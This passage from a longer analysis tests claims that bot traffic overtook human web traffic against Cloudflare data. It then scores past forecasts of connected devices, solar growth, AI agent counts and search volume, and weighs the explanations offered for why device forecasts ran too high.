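The row for early June 2025 is an estimate based on the other bots' 25-point lead over people at the time. The average comes from PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic as internet grows 19%*.

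On these figures, the bot share in June 2026 was about the same as in January 2025 and well below its June 2025 level. People's share rose in the second half of 2025, and from September they sometimes made more page requests than the "other bots" category, though still fewer than all bots combined. The bot share then rose four or five points in the first half of 2026, reversing part of an earlier fall. The review and the live chart may classify some requests differently, but bots led by 14 points in January 2025, and only a very large error would mean that people were ahead.

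PPC Land's *Bots now outnumber humans on the web* (2026) concluded that the composition of traffic had shifted materially within about six months. It compared the 57.4% share for all bots with a 2025 figure of 4.2% that covered only AI bots. The 2025 share for all bots was 56.5%, so the total had hardly changed.

Some observers said at the time that bots had overtaken people years earlier. Rynne Whitnah of IBM said in the company's *The web's top user?* that scrapers and search engines' indexing bots had outnumbered people "for quite a long time", and called the new figure "a bit of a shift, but not a seismic one". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that bots had overtaken people more than a decade earlier, which fits Incapsula's counts.

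*The Great Divergence* (Weiss, 2026), a Cloudflare report on first-quarter data published in the same month as the forecast, stated that bots already made 30.5% of all requests and more than half of page requests. It too called this majority a first in the web's history.

### Early, late or unscorable

Whether Prince's forecast was accurate depends on which bots and which requests he meant.

| What had to exceed human traffic | Level in June 2026 | Result |
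|---|---|---|
| All bots, page requests | 57.5%, against 42.5% for people | Had happened by January 2025 |
| All bots, all requests | 35%, against 65% | Open |
| AI bots, page requests | at most about 19%, against 42.5% | Open |
| AI bots, all requests | at most about 12%, against 65% | Open |

The estimates for AI bots assume that their share of all bot traffic is 34%, the same as their share of verified bot traffic. These estimates are probably too high, because AI bots made only 4.2% of page requests in 2025, or 8.7% including Googlebot.

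Prince says the crossing came faster than he predicted, which can be true only on the first reading. But on that reading, the crossing had already happened at least 14 months before he made the forecast, so he misjudged the traffic at the time. In March the press reported the forecast as being about AI bots. That version has not come true yet and is a long way from doing so.

The second reading best fits Prince's 20% baseline, and under that reading he may still be right. Bots made 35.5% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier, so the ratio of bot to human requests rose by 28%. If the ratio keeps rising at that rate, bots will make more requests than people by early 2029. But it rose faster between January and August 2026, and at that pace bots will pass people around the end of 2027, the first date Prince had in mind. The September jump would make that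 date earlier, but only because Cloudflare changed what it counts.

In some countries, bots already make more than half of all requests. Their share was 51.8% in the United States in the first 23 days of September and 80.8% in Singapore, compared with 11.8% in Mexico in June. These figures mainly reflect where bot operators rent servers. A quarter of the world's bot traffic in 2025 came from two cloud providers, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud.

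Prince's forecast cannot be scored as he stated it, because he did not specify which bots, which requests or which network he meant. If he had, he could have checked it the day he made it, and he would have found that one version was already true.

Flyingpenguin called the announcement a lie, because online traffic was still about two thirds human and a setting on Prince's own dashboard showed this. The post also argued that Prince had attributed to friendly agents traffic that mostly came from training crawlers, which Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl service would charge for.

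Cloudflare has a reasonable case for counting page requests. They leave out the images and scripts that a browser loads automatically, so they are closer to the number of pages that someone or something wanted to read. Weiss makes this argument, writing that machines outnumber people "at the level of individual page loads". Publishers also earn money when people open pages, and Prince told NBC News that "bots don't click on ads", as The Washington Times reported. The measure is sound, and Cloudflare Radar labels it accurately, but page requests don't support the words "human traffic online" or "for the first time in the Internet's history".

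Page requests greatly understate the time people spend online, because apps, streaming and endless feeds generate few page loads, as Tom's Hardware noted. Whitnah added that Google serves some pages to people from its own stored copies, which also lowers the human count.

Bots also don't receive every page they request. In June 2026, 36.9% of crawlers' requests ended in an error such as a refusal, up from about 10% in the second quarter of 2025, as more sites began to turn crawlers away. If all bots' requests failed at the June rate and people's never did, bots would have made 46% of the successful page requests. The same calculation for 2025 gives about 54%. These estimates are rough because they apply the failure rate of known crawlers to every bot, but they suggest that bots may have received a smaller share of the web's pages in 2026 than in 2025, even though they made a slightly larger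 share of the requests.

### Search crawlers, AI crawlers and agents

Three kinds of bot are easy to confuse in these figures. Search crawlers index pages so search engines can link to them. AI training crawlers collect text and images to build models. AI agents and assistants fetch pages in response to a user's request. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives their shares of bot traffic on Cloudflare's network, which appear to cover only verified bots.

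| Type of bot | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-engine crawlers | 33.0% | 29.6% | 26.1% |
| AI crawlers | 18.0% | 19.1% | 22.1% |
| AI search bots and assistants | no category | 10.5% | 10.4% |

Search crawlers were still the largest single category in the third quarter of 2026, but the AI categories combined had overtaken them. Flyingpenguin's claim that search crawlers led AI crawlers by a factor of two was true at the end of 2025, when Weiss put search crawlers at 36.3% and AI crawlers at 17.5%. By the time of Prince's announcement, the ratio had fallen to about 1.5.

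The AI crawlers mostly gather training data. In the third quarter of 2026 Cloudflare attributed 47.6% of AI crawling to training, 8.3% to search and 3.7% to users' requests. Another 38.9% came from crawlers with mixed purposes, mainly Googlebot. Weiss's figure of 89.3% for training includes all of this mixed crawling, although it also supplies Google's search results. PPC Land reported that training bots accounted for 50.6% of total traffic, but that figure is almost certainly a share of AI crawling, because it would otherwise have left less than 7% for every other kind of bot.

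Traffic from agents was growing fastest, from a very low level. Cloudflare found that crawling in response to users' questions rose more than 15-fold in 2025. This crawling followed a weekly rhythm and dipped between June and August, when students and office workers were away, so people's use of chatbots clearly drove it. The security company HUMAN measured a 7,851% increase in traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms, compared with 597% for scrapers, according to Osmonbekov. All AI-driven traffic nearly tripled in 2025, but agents remained a tiny part of it, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026). Training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic.

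An increase of 7,851% means that agent traffic became almost 80 times as large. Such a rate is a poor guide to future growth when the starting level is close to zero. Weiss put agents at 0.16% of verified bot traffic in early 2026. If agent traffic grew 80-fold in each of the next two years, it would be about ten times as large as all verified bot traffic is now. The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days came from extrapolating a brief burst of growth in the same way.

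The agents' measured share depends heavily on which bots Cloudflare recognises as agents. Claude-User, which fetches pages for users of Anthropic's chatbot, rose from below 3.1% of verified bot traffic in May 2026 to 10.8% in June. TechnologyChecker thinks this was because Cloudflare began verifying it that month. By September it had fallen to 5.7%. These shares are hard to reconcile with the 3.7% of AI crawling that Cloudflare attributes to users' requests, unless that breakdown omits Claude-User or puts it under another purpose.

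Bots were ahead of humans even without agents, although Prince credited "agentic traffic" with the crossing. A generous estimate is that Claude-User accounted for 11% of bots' page requests in June, the same as its share of verified bot traffic. Removing those requests would still leave bots with more than 54% of the remainder. Agents may well explain part of the rise since December 2025.

### Costly traffic

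Bots can account for a much larger share of a website's costs than of its requests or page views. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots caused at least 65% of its most expensive traffic but only about 35% of its page views. Bots therefore caused about three and a half times as much of the expensive traffic per page view as people did.

Crawlers' requests often take more work to serve than people's because crawlers read different pages. Websites keep copies of popular pages in caches close to the reader, and people mostly request those pages. Crawlers often work through a whole site in order, including pages that nobody has opened for months, which the site has to fetch from its central servers. PPC Land, describing work by Cloudflare and ETH Zurich researchers, adds that these scans also push popular pages out of the cache, so people's requests take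 more work to serve too. Many copies of a crawler often run at once, and a site may count each one as a new visitor.

None of the headline shares of bot traffic is the right number for a website owner deciding how many servers to pay for, because a site could get two thirds of its page views from people and still spend most of its server budget on bots.

### A forecast of a thousand to one

In August 2026 Cloudflare's chief financial officer, Thomas Seifert, made a bolder forecast, telling investors that non-human traffic could be "as much as 1,000 times" human traffic in five years if current trends continued, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026). Seifert did not expect human traffic to decline, and he conceded that his predictions had been wrong before.

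On current trends, neither of Cloudflare's measures would reach 1,000 bot requests for every human request within five years. Bots made 0.55 requests for every human request in the third quarter of 2026. At the past year's growth rate of 28%, that ratio would be about 1.9 in five years, a bot share of 65%. To reach 1,000 by then, it would have to multiply by 4.5 every year. The ratio for page requests was 1.35 in June 2026, almost the same as in January 2025, so there is little growth to project.

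The forecast makes more sense as a claim about agents. In Prince's camera example, an agent visits 1,000 times as many sites as a person does for the same task. If that were true of online tasks in general, and people handed half of them to agents, non-human traffic would be about 1,000 times human traffic. Both the multiplier and the half are guesses. Sandi Besen of IBM described a research agent as making about 20 searches for one question, and SiliconANGLE wrote of hundreds of websites. With a multiplier of 20, the same shift would make non-human traffic about 20 times human traffic.

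## Which errors were systematic, and who made them

Nearly all forecasts of the number of objects that would go online were too high, while forecasts of phones and traffic were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. People have blamed the high forecasts on commercial interest, loose definitions, exponential extrapolation, counting every object that could go online, copying, and moving the date after a miss. Each explanation implies a different pattern of errors, so the forecasts scored so far can help distinguish between them.

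### Commercial interest

IEEE Spectrum blamed "arithmetic and avarice" for the disagreement among device counts. Janna Anderson, who studies emerging technologies at Elon University, told the magazine that enthusiastic predictions come more often from people who market the technology and those "whose bottom line is somehow impacted" by them. If commercial interest was the main cause of the errors, companies should have overestimated everything they stood to gain from.

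Ericsson and Cisco provide a test, because both sell network equipment and gain at least as much from growth in phones and traffic as from connected refrigerators.

| Forecasts by Ericsson and Cisco | Forecast ratios | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Phones, other subscriptions and traffic (8 forecasts) | 0.70 to 3.1 | 0.94 |
| All connected devices, or the IoT alone (5 forecasts) | 1.1 to 2.3 | about 1.2 |

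Six of the eight forecasts in the top row were within about 20% of the outcome, and five of the eight were too low. All five device forecasts were too high. The companies had much the same commercial interest in both kinds of growth, so that interest alone cannot explain the difference. Operators bill for phones and measure traffic, but nobody had a reliable count of connected objects. Commercial optimism may distort forecasts more when there is less data to check them against.

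Analyst firms did no better than equipment makers. Cisco's 2016 forecast of IoT devices in 2020 was 1.4 times the later count, while those of Gartner, IHS Markit and IDC were 1.8 to 2.5 times the count. But the analysts were not neutral either, because they sell reports to companies that hope to enter a growing market. The European Union does not sell meters, and its target for smart meters was still about 1.6 times the outcome. This is also weak evidence about neutral forecasters, because governments set targets partly to raise the outcome.

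Commercial interest is easier to see in which forecasts companies publicise. Microsoft quoted only the top of McKinsey's range for the value of the IoT, and Cisco opened its announcement about failing projects with IDC's forecast of 82 billion devices. A company can mislead this way without making a biased forecast itself.

### What 1,606 experts expected of 2025

Anderson's remark drew on a canvass of experts that she helped run. Pew Research Center's *The Internet of Things Will Thrive by 2025* (2014), produced with Elon University, asked whether the IoT would have "widespread and beneficial effects on the everyday lives of the public by 2025". Of the 1,606 people who answered, 83% said yes and 17% no.

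The respondents were not a random sample. According to Pew Research Center, between November 2013 and January 2014 the organisers invited more than 12,000 experts and interested members of the public to answer eight questions, and 2,551 answered at least one. At most 13% of those invited answered the question about the internet of things, and people excited by the subject may have been more likely to answer it.

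The question also combined two forecasts: that the effects would be widespread and that they would be beneficial. People who expected widespread but harmful effects had to answer no, as did people who expected hardly any effects. One professor predicted effects that would be "widespread but pernicious". Most of those who worried about the trend still expected more objects to go online, so the share who doubted the growth itself must have been well below 17%.

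The table scores the main expectations against evidence from the years since.

| Expectation for 2025 | Later evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Many more objects would be connected | About 21 billion IoT devices in 2025, up from 11.3 billion in 2020 | Right |
| The effects would be widespread and beneficial | No agreed threshold for either word | Depends on the judge |
| People would control nearly everything in their homes remotely | By about 2020, 10% of households in developed countries used devices such as robot vacuum cleaners | Wrong |
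| Wearable and portable devices would add augmented reality to what people see | Ericsson found that augmented reality had not spread as expected | Mostly wrong |
| Appliances would wait until demand for electricity had peaked | 59% of EU consumers were still on flat or regulated prices | Mostly wrong |
| Voice commands would advance, but links from brain to network would not be typical | Smart speakers sold better than expected, and brain links remained experimental | Right |

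The experts were right about the direction of change but often wrong about how far it would go in eleven years. The sceptics also made mistakes. A consultant who expected networked wearables to remain "a toy for the wealthy" was too pessimistic, since wearables sold better than IoT Analytics had first assumed.

Doc Searls, a journalist then at Harvard's Berkman Center, predicted that "countless trillions of things" would be online by 2025. About 31 billion devices, including phones and computers, were connected that year. But Searls counted an object as online if it had a record on a server, even if the object had no electronics. His example was a printed code stuck to a cable modem. If objects with printed codes count, trillions of things were online long before he wrote.

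The canvass can't confirm Anderson's remark, because Pew Research Center's overview doesn't break down the answers by employer. The overview quotes enthusiasts at Google and Salesforce, and sceptics including a self-employed consultant and a librarian. But it also quotes a sceptical partner in a technology firm, and the editors chose which answers to print.

### Loose definitions and copied numbers

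A forecast that uses a loose definition should look worse when checked against a narrower count, and matching the definitions should remove the error. In Eseye's comparison, matching them lowers the forecast ratio from 5.6 to 2.3, which removes half of the apparent error on a logarithmic scale.

Definitions had nothing to do with the largest errors, which were in IDTechEx's forecasts of radio tags. Mismatched definitions should also make forecasts look too low about as often as too high, unless critics always happen to choose the narrower count. Loose definitions therefore explain much of the confusion about the size of the errors, but not their direction.

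Vague units may also be why some bad forecasts took longer to discredit, since a forecaster could find some count that did not contradict the forecast. For example, one reading of Matthew Prince's forecast about bots was already true on the day he made it.

If forecasters copied one another, their forecasts would agree more closely than their methods justify. The identical totals from Ericsson and Cisco look suspicious for this reason. The trade press then repeated the number, as did the writer Patrick Tucker in the Pew canvass, where he cited Cisco for 50 billion devices by 2020. The organisers singled out his description of the IoT as a good one, but adding his answer to a tally of expert opinion would count Cisco's forecast again.

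By 2016, however, forecasters were no longer simply repeating one figure. Their forecasts of IoT devices in 2020 ranged from about 16 billion to 28 billion once phones and computers are excluded, and all were too high. Copying can only spread an existing error, so it cannot explain why forecasts that appear independent all erred in the same direction.

### Growth that had not started yet

Critics often say that technology forecasters simply extend an exponential curve. If so, their forecasts should match a projection that continues the growth rate they had already measured. The table compares the two for four forecasts.

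| Forecast | Ratio of published forecast to outcome | Ratio if earlier growth had simply continued |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester, devices in 2010 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| IDTechEx, radio tags in 2019 | 35 | 0.9 |
| Cisco (2011), devices in 2020 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| RAIN Alliance, tag chips in 2025 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last column uses growth from 2003 to 2005 for Forrester, 2005 to 2009 for IDTechEx, and 2023 to 2024 for the RAIN Alliance. For Cisco, it uses the best available counts for 2003 and 2010, which come from different firms.

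Yearly tag sales rose from about 1 billion in 2005 to 2.3 billion in 2009, or 23% a year, by IDTechEx's own later counts. Ten more years at that rate would have given 18 billion in 2019, close to the actual 20.1 billion. IDTechEx instead assumed growth of 77% a year. Its original count for 2005 was lower, at 600 million, which implies faster growth up to 2009, but even that trend would have given only 66 billion, less than a tenth of its forecast.

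Forrester also expected growth to speed up sharply, and to some extent it did. Both firms forecast a surge because they thought cheap chips would cause one, not because they had extrapolated past growth.

Continuing a trend is not a safe alternative. In Cisco's case, the number of devices had grown tenfold in seven years, so continuing that trend would have given about 134 billion. The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days did extrapolate a trend, from two exceptional years, and it was even further off. Assuming steady exponential growth therefore produces large errors over long horizons, but in this record the errors go in both directions, so the assumption cannot be the main reason the published device forecasts were all too high.

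### Objects that could go online

If forecasters assumed that every device that could be connected would be, the worst errors should come from those who counted objects without applying an adoption rate. Forecasts should also be more accurate where someone requires or pays owners to connect their devices.

The record best fits this explanation. NTT DoCoMo and Ericsson both counted objects without applying an adoption rate. DoCoMo's forecast was about five times too high, and the IoT part of Ericsson's was 3.5 times too high. McKinsey applied adoption rates and had a smaller error, though it too expected faster adoption.

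The second prediction also holds. Connections exceeded Ericsson's 2017 forecast in China, where the state backed them. Smart-meter installations fell short of the EU's target, which countries could opt out of.

People had much less reason to connect most other objects than to connect mobile phones. Assuming near-universal adoption was still understandable in 2010, because the same assumption would have worked well for phones.

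The weakness of this explanation is that few forecasters published their methods. DoCoMo and Ericsson gave enough detail to show how they counted, but Gartner and IDC may have used careful adoption rates that were simply too high. That would be a different error, though it would also lead to an overestimate.

### What forecasters did after a miss

A forecaster can keep a number and postpone its target year. Juniper Research came close to doing this when it followed its forecast for 2021 with a slightly higher one for 2022. Most other firms, including Ericsson and Gartner, cut the number instead. Postponing the date was more common among people who later defended the old forecasts by saying the 50 billion would still come.

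Forecasters more often kept a target, or cut it too little, so that reaching it required faster growth. Forrester did this in 2005, and IoT Analytics did it in 2021 and 2022. The RAIN Alliance's current forecast for 2029 also requires growth far above the recent rate.

Tucker's answer to the Pew canvass suggests that Cisco did the same. In 2011 Evans put the 2010 total at 12.5 billion devices and expected it to double every five years, which would have made about 19 billion by 2013. Tucker gave Cisco's count for 2013 as 13 billion, about 6 billion fewer. The forecast for 2020 stayed at 50 billion, so the growth needed to reach it rose from 15% to 21% a year.

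This pattern is useful because readers can detect it before the target date. It does not prove that a forecast will fail, since growth sometimes speeds up, as it did after 2005. But the Forrester and IoT Analytics forecasts, whose target years have passed, both missed by a wide margin.

### How much evidence there is

All eight forecasts of connected devices for 2020 made between 2010 and 2016 were too high, but they are weaker evidence of bias than eight independent forecasts would be. They came from six firms that were forecasting the same market for the same year and reading one another's work. Eight independent forecasts, each with an even chance of being too high or too low, would all be too high one time in 256. If these eight amount to only two independent forecasts, the chance is one in four.

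The choice of cases is another source of bias, because large misses such as the forecast of 50 billion are far better known than Machina Research's forecast of 12 billion for the same year.

Some firms also counted the outcomes of their own forecasts. Stephen Carson of Ericsson told the IoT M2M Council in January 2020 that the real total was nearly 23 billion: 8.7 billion subscriptions, 1.7 billion cellular machine connections and 12.5 billion other connections. IoT Analytics counted 21.3 billion at the end of that year. The forecast of 50 billion looks slightly better against Carson's figure, at 2.2 times the total instead of 2.3. Ericsson's later counts also made its forecasts look more accurate, usually by 10–20%. This difference is too small to change any conclusion about the early forecasts, but it matters for recent ones that were off by a similar amount.

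Carson also said that Ericsson had made no real predictions until 2015 and that those were "basically right". "Basically right" is fair for Ericsson's later device forecasts, which were off by 10–30%, but Carson overlooked the smartphone and laptop forecasts that Ericsson made in 2011 and later reviewed.

### How accurate technology forecasts are in general

Several researchers have checked every forecast they could in a fixed set of documents, instead of relying on examples they remembered. The share that proved right ranged from 14% to almost 90% from study to study.

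The oldest forecasts come from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked a panel to rate all 100. Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that eight experts used a five-point scale, from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and that a forecast passed if its average rating was "Okay" or better. About 45% passed. Forecasts of business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes did well, but those of human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives did not.

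Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that many to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident, but their wording is ambiguous.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) applied a stricter test of timing, which allowed an error of up to 30% of the forecast's horizon. A ten-year forecast could therefore be up to three years early or late. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used the same rule. Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from population to space travel, and could check 435 of them.

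*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed.

| Study | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | Good average rating from eight judges | 45%; computing and communications about 80% |
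| Fye and colleagues | Event happened within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years ahead; 14% beyond |
| Mullins | Event happened within 30% of the horizon | 35%; technology 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | Technology demonstrated, on sale or in trial use anywhere by 2020 | 76%; information technology 87%, physical technology 65% |

The figures by horizon for Fye and colleagues come from Kott and Perconti. The last row gives average scores because the judges could award partial credit.

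Much of the disagreement comes from how success is defined. Kott and Perconti scored whether a technology was ready, because armies may not buy a weapon until they need it. By that standard, DoCoMo's forecast of mobile links for 40 million refrigerators would be entirely correct if a single model with such a link were on sale, but it would count as wrong under the rule used by Fye and colleagues.

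Ericsson's forecast of 50 billion connected devices also fails the timing rule. It was made about eleven years ahead, so the rule allowed it to be at most three years and a few months late. Ericsson's 2019 forecast of total network traffic passes, because it was only about three months late. The 2017 forecast of cellular connections fails, because it looked six years ahead and the world reached the predicted level more than two years early.

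Results for the same 81 military forecasts depended on the scoring rule. The average score was 76%, but 81% of the forecasts were at least half right, and 89% pointed to a promising direction for research. Kott and Perconti had also left out vague statements and removed conditions such as "if sufficient progress is made". The weakest category, weapons aimed at visible targets, included two pairs of forecasts that nearly contradicted each other within each pair on whether lasers and electromagnetic guns would be available, so each pair was likely to produce about one hit and one miss whatever happened.

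Measured accuracy also depends on which documents are chosen. In Mullins's study, 68% of the checked forecasts from one NASA report were right, compared with 16% from a 1964 study based on expert opinion. Forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 48% of the time. The choice of documents may explain why the long-range forecasts she checked did so much better than the 14% in the earlier study, which used the same rule.

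Mullins found that the success rate did not decline with longer horizons, but the rule for counting a forecast as successful becomes more lenient as the horizon grows. A ten-year forecast gets a six-year window, and a thirty-year forecast gets an eighteen-year one. A steady success rate therefore means that errors, measured in years, grew with the horizon.

Both studies also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, which would make the device forecasts an exception. However, Mullins could measure timing only for events that had happened, 236 of the 423 in her main analysis. This excludes many of the most optimistic forecasts, such as a trillion radio tags a year by 2015, which is still unmet. The balance between early and late forecasts is therefore weaker evidence against a general bias than it appears.

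Her claim that every method beat a random guess is also doubtful. She estimated that a guess would succeed 21% of the time, while expert opinion succeeded 17%. She tested only whether each method was worse than guessing, and a lack of evidence that a method was worse does not show that it was better. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, was not convinced by the random guess as a baseline and suggested comparing forecasts with a poll of educated people or a simple extension of the trend.

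Muehlhauser gave no hit rate of his own and concluded that past exercises teach little. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, often wrote too vaguely for anyone to check, and had little incentive to be accurate. A forecaster can also score well by predicting only easy things. The blog Cold Takes, which compared the predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, also found no clear numerical cutoff between a fair record and a bad one.

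The studies agree most on how accuracy differed between fields. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* reports that a 1976 review by George Wise found success rates from 18% for housing technology to 78% in the best field. Forecasts about computers were more accurate than others in three of the studies in the table. Albright, quoted by Kott and Perconti, attributes this to the steady rate at which computing was already improving and getting cheaper in 1967.

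Connected objects combine information technology with physical installation. Sarma's five-cent radio tag arrived roughly on time, but its expected mass market did not. So engineers can be good at forecasting what a device will do and cost but poor at forecasting how many people will use it. The military study mainly measured the first skill, whereas device counts measure the second.

### The opposite error: solar power

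The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, repeatedly projected too little growth in solar power. For years its main scenarios showed annual installations levelling off, while actual installations kept rising each year. The IEA presents these projections as scenarios based on stated policies, not forecasts, and Ericsson similarly called its figure of 50 billion connected devices a vision, but readers used both as forecasts.

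Assuming level installations can produce a very large error, even though it sounds cautious. If a country installs 10 units of capacity this year and the same amount in each of the next ten years, it adds 100 units over that decade. If installations instead grow by 30% a year, it adds about 550, and the level forecast is less than a fifth of the outcome.

The IEA expected a measured trend to stop, while IDTechEx expected one to speed up more than threefold. Both would have been more accurate if they had assumed growth would continue at the same rate, but that assumption would have been badly wrong for forecasts of device numbers after 2010.

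Solar panels and radio tags both became cheap, so the difference between the two cases depends more on what a buyer had to do next. The owner of a solar farm can sell electricity, which everyone already uses, through an existing grid, and many governments also guaranteed a price. Cheaper panels therefore made the whole investment more attractive. A shop that bought cheaper tags still had to install the same readers and connect its old software.

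## What the record implies for forecasts of AI deployment

Adding an AI agent to software a company already runs takes far less work than fitting a sensor to a rubbish bin. But the company may still have to reorganise its work before the agent helps much, as shops had to with radio tags. Forecasts of AI deployment could therefore be too high, like the device forecasts, or too low, like the solar projections. A few of these AI forecasts have already reached their target dates.

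### 1.3 billion agents

In November 2025 Microsoft launched Agent 365, a product for managing AI agents, and cited IDC's prediction of 1.3 billion agents by 2028. A footnote in the announcement, Microsoft (2025), traces the number to a May 2025 IDC publication that Microsoft sponsored. ITPro's *Microsoft expects 1.3 billion AI agents to be in operation by 2028* attributes the forecast to Microsoft itself, so a reader could easily mistake one forecast for two.

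IDC has since published lower numbers. IDC's *Agent Adoption* (2025), which introduced a new forecasting model that December, forecasts just over 1 billion active agents in 2029. IDC later gave a base count of 28.6 million for 2025 and a forecast of 2.2 billion for 2030. TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) gives the figure for 2026 as 79.4 million. If the number grows steadily from 2026 to 2030, by about 130% a year, it will reach about 420 million in 2028. The Microsoft-sponsored forecast is three times as high.

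At that growth rate, a threefold difference amounts to a delay of only 16 months. IDC may also have switched from counting all agents to counting only those in active use.

Counting agents is harder than counting devices. A water meter is one object that stays in place for years, whereas anyone can copy an agent, run it for an hour and delete it. One agent may serve ten thousand employees, or start a dozen others to help with a task. IDC counts four kinds: agents built into existing applications, standalone products, agents that employees assemble without writing code, and agents that developers build from scratch for one company. Agents built into applications are the most common today, and IDC expects those that employees assemble to be the most common by 2030.

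Both kinds are easy to create and then ignore. ITPro reported that Microsoft's customers created over a million custom agents in one quarter, 130% more than in the quarter before. Like a count of devices shipped, that figure includes every agent created, whether or not anyone uses it. If the growth rate had lasted for two years, customers would have been creating nearly 800 million agents a quarter.

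The base count comes from IDC's own model. Mobile operators have records of SIMs because they bill for each one, but software companies have mostly charged for each human user. Gartner has warned of "agent washing", in which vendors rename chatbots and assistants as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents offered real ones, according to Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025).

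Several companies that helped produce or publicise these counts would gain from a large number. Microsoft sells tools for managing agents. According to TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个* (2026), IDC repeated its forecast in July 2026 in a report on "daily active agents", a measure proposed by Robin Li, the founder of the Chinese AI company Baidu. IDC published the forecast again in September with Inspur, which makes AI servers, according to TMTPost's *IDC：智能体重塑算力基础设施* (2026). As with connected devices, nobody has a reliable count against which to check optimistic forecasts.

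### How much each agent will do

IDC forecasts the work agents will do as well as their number, and it expects the work to grow much faster.

| | 2025 | 2030 (forecast) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active agents | 28.6 million | 2.2 billion | 77-fold |
| Tasks a year | 44 billion | 415 trillion | 9,400-fold |
| Tasks per agent per day | 4 | 510 | 120-fold |

The last row follows from the other two. On a logarithmic scale, slightly more than half of the forecast growth in tasks comes from each agent doing more. IDC's forecast of the number of agents could therefore be right even if its forecast of their work is wrong by a factor of a hundred. Cisco's forecasts had the same weakness, because a connected machine might be a meter or a camera, which produce very different amounts of traffic.

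IDC's forecasts for tokens, the word fragments that language models process, are inconsistent. In December 2025 it forecast that agents would perform 217 billion actions a day in 2029, using 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls". That is 17 per action, or about a dozen words if they are all tokens. Its later forecast for 2030 is about 150 quintillion tokens for the year, or 370,000 per task. If both forecasts were right, total use would rise more than 100,000-fold between 2029 and 2030, while the number of agents roughly doubled. IDC may have counted calls to other software in one forecast and tokens in the other, or made a mistake with the units. This is unfortunate because AI companies meter tokens for billing, so a token forecast could be checked against records, much as Ericsson checks its traffic forecasts.

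### Did people stop using search engines?

In February 2024, Gartner predicted that "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" by 2026 as people turned to chatbots. It did not give a starting volume or define traditional search. TheWrap's *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?* described the prediction as aggressive, since Microsoft's Bing had gained little market share from its chatbot in 2023. Search marketers were more ready to expect a change. Only 20% of those who answered a poll thought search volume would stay the same, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Only 20% Of SEOs Think Search Volume Won't Change By 2026* (2024).

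Google's search volume has grown instead. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that queries were growing at the fastest rate in five years (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Clicks on Google's ads rose by 8% in the third quarter (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026). Google handles about three quarters of desktop searches (PPC Land, *Google holds 73.7% of desktop searches*, 2026). For the total to fall by a quarter while Google held steady, all the other sites would have had to lose about 95% of their searches. In fact, Amazon, Bing, YouTube and a group of smaller sites had gained share from Google.

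The best evidence for Gartner's forecast comes from the data company Datos's panel of desktop users. Google searches per user fell by nearly 20% in the US in the year to the end of 2025, but by only 2–3% in Europe, according to Seoteric's *Google searches per U.S. user fell nearly 20% YoY*. The US figure then recovered from 95.3 searches in December to 102.5 in March, according to PPC Land's *AI still under 2% but growing*. The panel excludes phones, and total searches can rise even when searches per user fall.

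Chatbot use was also too small to have caused a 20% fall. AI tools' share of desktop activity had risen from 0.42% to 0.77%, compared with about 10% for traditional search engines, according to PPC Land's *Traditional search holds steady while query language evolves* (2026). Seoteric suggests, more plausibly, that AI answers on the results page save people from searching again.

Gartner's forecast could still hold under a narrow definition of traditional search. Pichai credited Google's AI investments with the growth in queries, some of which people type into AI Mode, a version of Google Search that works like a chatbot. If those queries do not count as traditional, traditional volume may have grown more slowly or even fallen. But Gartner was advising advertisers, who still spend more on Google Search each year. The search specialist Duane Forrester (2026) points out in *Google Search Queries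 Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* that revenue growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, but revenue was still growing.

Gartner's forecast of search volume was too low because Gartner expected people to change their habits too quickly. The device forecasts that were too high had the same flaw.

### Business adoption

In late 2024 IDC predicted that half of all organisations would be using agents for specific business functions by 2025. Its figures for the end of 2025 were lower, with 40% of US companies and 27% of Chinese companies having put agents into production. *Preparing for the Agent Economy*, a set of IDC slides (Perilli, 2026), appears to put the share using agents across several business areas at 21% in November 2025 and 29% in March 2026.

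| Forecast | Made | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner: traditional search volume down 25% by 2026 | February 2024 | Google queries growing at the fastest rate in five years | Wrong, unless AI Mode is left out |
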